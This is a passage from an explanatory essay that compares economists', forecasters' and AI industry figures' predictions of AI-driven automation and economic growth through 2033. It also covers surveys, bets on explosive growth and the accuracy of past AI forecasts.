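Y is growth and S is the scenario. The first term is the average spread in growth that would remain if everyone knew which scenario was coming. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing. The researchers split each term again, into the uncertainty within each economist's own forecast and the disagreement between economists. For growth in 2030, the parts were:

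| | Uncertainty within each forecast | Disagreement between economists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about what happens to the economy in a given scenario is about fifty times as large as disagreement about the pace of AI. For labour force participation in 2050, the figures are 39.7% for the economy and 0.2% for the pace of AI. This contradicts Cunningham, who concluded from published forecasts that people disagree much more about AI than about economics.

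The result depends partly on these economists expecting even rapid AI to add little to growth. An economist near the top of the range gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and one near the bottom gave it 6.7%. That difference changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 percentage points if rapid AI adds one point to growth, but by 2.7 points if it adds 20, as some people at AI companies expect. Cunningham's table includes much more extreme forecasts than the survey does, so both conclusions could be right about the people they cover.

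Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also means that disagreement about which of them is likelier counts as disagreement about economics. This probably matters little, because a rough calculation suggests that counting it as disagreement about AI progress instead would still leave disagreement about economics almost ten times as large. A bigger problem is that participants may have pictured different things when they read the same scenario. Many of those who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in office work and slower progress in robotics.

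Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) offers a third explanation, that the two groups have different beliefs about the world before they consider AI. The economists' written reasons fit this quite well, since the economists relied heavily on past growth rates and past technologies.

### What these forecasts imply about automation

Growth forecasts are the easiest to convert into a share of the economy automated. If US growth would be 2% a year without further automation, which is the economists' median for the slow scenario, any extra growth over the next seven years has to come from AI. The low end of each range below uses the earlier formula in which AI is free and every displaced worker finds a new job. The high end uses Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, in which a given amount of automation produces less growth.

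| Forecast | Growth per year | Share of US paid work automated by the end of 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | 3% to 4% |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 6% to 10% |
| Two economists who are very optimistic about AI | 4% to 5% | 8% to 20% |
| Lower end of what Anthropic's chief executive thinks possible | 10% | 25% or more |

The economists' overall forecast is therefore close to Hilton's "few percent". But the conversion counts all extra growth as automation, although some would come from people working faster with AI's help. Building data centres also adds to growth, and could be enough on its own to make a forecast of 3.3% correct. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports an estimate that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the year to September 2026.

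A collapse in AI spending would lower economic growth, but the data centres already built would go on doing just as much work. Macroeconomists in a survey described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) saw such a collapse as the likeliest cause of the next recession, and their most common answer put the start of that recession in 2029 or later.

Forecasts of labour force participation are harder to use because nobody knows what fraction of the people whose work AI takes over will stop looking for jobs, and those who move to another job don't affect participation. The economists expect participation in 2030 to be 2.2 percentage points lower under the rapid scenario than under the slow one, which is 3.6% of the labour force. If the fraction who stop looking is a half, AI would have automated about 7% more work in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, and if it is a quarter, about 14%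 more.

The forecast of hours in which people use AI is the closest to a measure of automation. Interpolating between the 2030 and 2050 medians suggests that people will use AI in about 12% of working hours in 2033, or 28% in the rapid scenario. In 2025, workers saved roughly 28 hours for every 100 hours in which they used AI. If that ratio holds and half of the time saved is due to automation, AI would be doing about 1.7% of paid work in 2033, or 3.9% in the rapid scenario. Both figures leave out work that AI does with no employee involved, and better models will probably save more time per hour of use.

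The institute also runs a regular expert panel, which expects more AI use than the economists do. Aigazine reports that the panel forecasts AI use in 18% of US working hours by 2030. By the same method, that would mean about 2.5% of paid work.

### Dates for AI that can do most jobs

In its eighth round, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AI will match people at most jobs, using a demanding definition. AI had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the one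 in four gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance by 2033 is smaller.

Users of Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, expect it sooner. In January 2026 their forecast for "strong AGI" was 2033, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), published by the Washington think tank FAI.

These dates are poor predictors of how much work AI will automate. AI could do a third of all paid work and still fail the panel's definition because it was bad at one profession. It could also meet the definition but automate very little, since few employers would pay five times a worker's wage for the same output.

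The two measures give very different results for farming. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines can produce anything at all in an industry without people. Machines already do most of the work that medieval farmers did by hand, but farms would produce nothing if everyone left, so agriculture has not yet reached adequacy, the first milestone on this measure.

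In an institute's spring survey, about 80% of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public thought the world at the end of 2030 would look a lot like 2026 (cited in Pethokoukis, 2026, *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*).

### Bets on explosive growth

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, betting on such growth is worthwhile only for someone who thinks its chance is above 20%. By November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had also bet on it, and the economist Robin Hanson had bet against it.

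The two sides agreed on the odds themselves, so the 20% isn't a market estimate. Money would also be worth less to the winners if the world suddenly became much richer. Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett tried to solve this problem in their *Explosive Growth Bet* by agreeing to pay in shares of the S&P 500. They bet, at the same odds of four to one, on whether world output will grow by 30% in one year before 2043.

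MacAskill's side could lose even if Hilton is badly wrong. In the simple model with free AI, growth of 15% would require AI to take over about 6% of the remaining human work in one year. If AI's share of paid work instead rose steadily to 30% by 2033, growth would be only about 12% a year.

### From the slowest forecasts to the fastest

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who expect the slowest automation, because they think organisations will take decades to change however good the models are. Their view would fit a share in the low single digits in 2033 and doesn't involve AI speeding up its own research. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, which is similar and also leaves out research. Cunningham quotes Acemoglu as saying that half a percent of extra productivity in a decade is better than nothing but disappointing compared with what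 the industry has promised.

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs came closest to forecasting what share of the economy AI will automate. In 2023 they estimated that generative AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. They gave no date, but noted that productivity booms have usually started about twenty years after a breakthrough, when half of businesses had adopted the technology. If AI follows that pattern, most of this automation would come after 2033.

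Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that even an explosion in AI's abilities would be unlikely to push economic growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is more reasonable, because AI will affect output with "long and variable lags". Since they already assume very capable AI, their forecast would probably change little if AI did not speed up its own research. Gad Levanon, another economist, expects growth of 3% to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession.

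In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, they said they expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. Their GATE model gives much faster growth, but Erdil has said he doesn't expect growth of 30% a year over the next ten years. He puts less weight on AI speeding up its own research, so his view needs little adjustment for comparison with Hilton's.

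The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects everything else to happen quickly because AI will do AI research. Its model forecasts fully automated AI programmers by 2031, according to FAI. If AI did not speed up its own research, that date would probably slip a little, and the later milestones would slip much more.

Planned Obsolescence depends just as heavily on AI speeding up its own research. It expects that AI could carry on some AI research without people within a couple of years. About two years later, removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people, and within another year human involvement would only slow it down. The resulting systems would learn new skills from far less data, including the skills needed to run mines and chip factories with robots. Without this speedup, there is no obvious reason for AI to automate physical work so soon after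 research.

People who run or work at AI companies give the highest estimates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AI could raise economic growth to roughly 10% to 15% a year, and in 2025 he suggested that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% or more in the next decade. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy to double during the 2030s, possibly more than once.

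EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Jack Clark linked the $44 trillion figure to "singularity-like conditions" and called it outlandish. To reach it from about $32 trillion, GDP would have to grow roughly 8% to 10% a year, including inflation. That is less extreme than it sounds, since it is close to the top of Hilton's forecast.

Amodei's growth range doesn't strictly require AI to speed up its own research. On the extreme path by Korinek and colleagues, growth gets that high with almost no contribution from research. The slow forecasts would change little even if AI did speed up its own research, because they assume that customers, managers and regulators determine how fast AI is adopted.

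### How past forecasts have fared

People have repeatedly underestimated what AI could do. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. That autumn, the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

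Even short-range forecasts have quickly become outdated. In spring 2026, the panel's experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Hilton's was about three years behind by late 2026, and OpenAI's projection for itself missed by much less.

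Growth forecasts have erred in the other direction. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that information technology would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. FAI finds that growth beat that rate in only two years between 2002 and 2024, one during a housing bubble and the other during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil later called the weak productivity figures a puzzle and suggested that GDP misses much of the value of free digital services. If he is right, AI could also do a lot of valuable work without raising measured growth.

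More recent forecasts of this kind have little time left to come true. By January 2026, Elon Musk had predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. American productivity was growing by 2.4% a year in the third quarter, so growth would have to multiply within months. GATE's default projection of 23% world growth in 2027 looks just as unlikely. Amodei's unemployment forecast runs to 2030, but so far job losses are mostly limited to young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and researchers still dispute how many of those losses AI caused.

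Some of the economists' forecasts may be too cautious. They expected people to use AI in 10.1% of working hours by 2030, but the figure had already reached 5.7% by August 2025. If it rises by another two percentage points a year, it will pass 10% before the end of 2027. They also expected workers' share of output to be 54.3% in 2030, or 52.0% in the rapid scenario. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026. However, the economists' survey may have used a slightly different data series, and AI is only one possible cause of the lower share.

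It's hard to say whose forecasts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts about the Olympiad, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

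Faster AI progress has not yet led people to expect much faster economic growth. Karger and colleagues compared their results with a panel round from February 2026. Participants in that round thought the rapid scenario was more likely, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.
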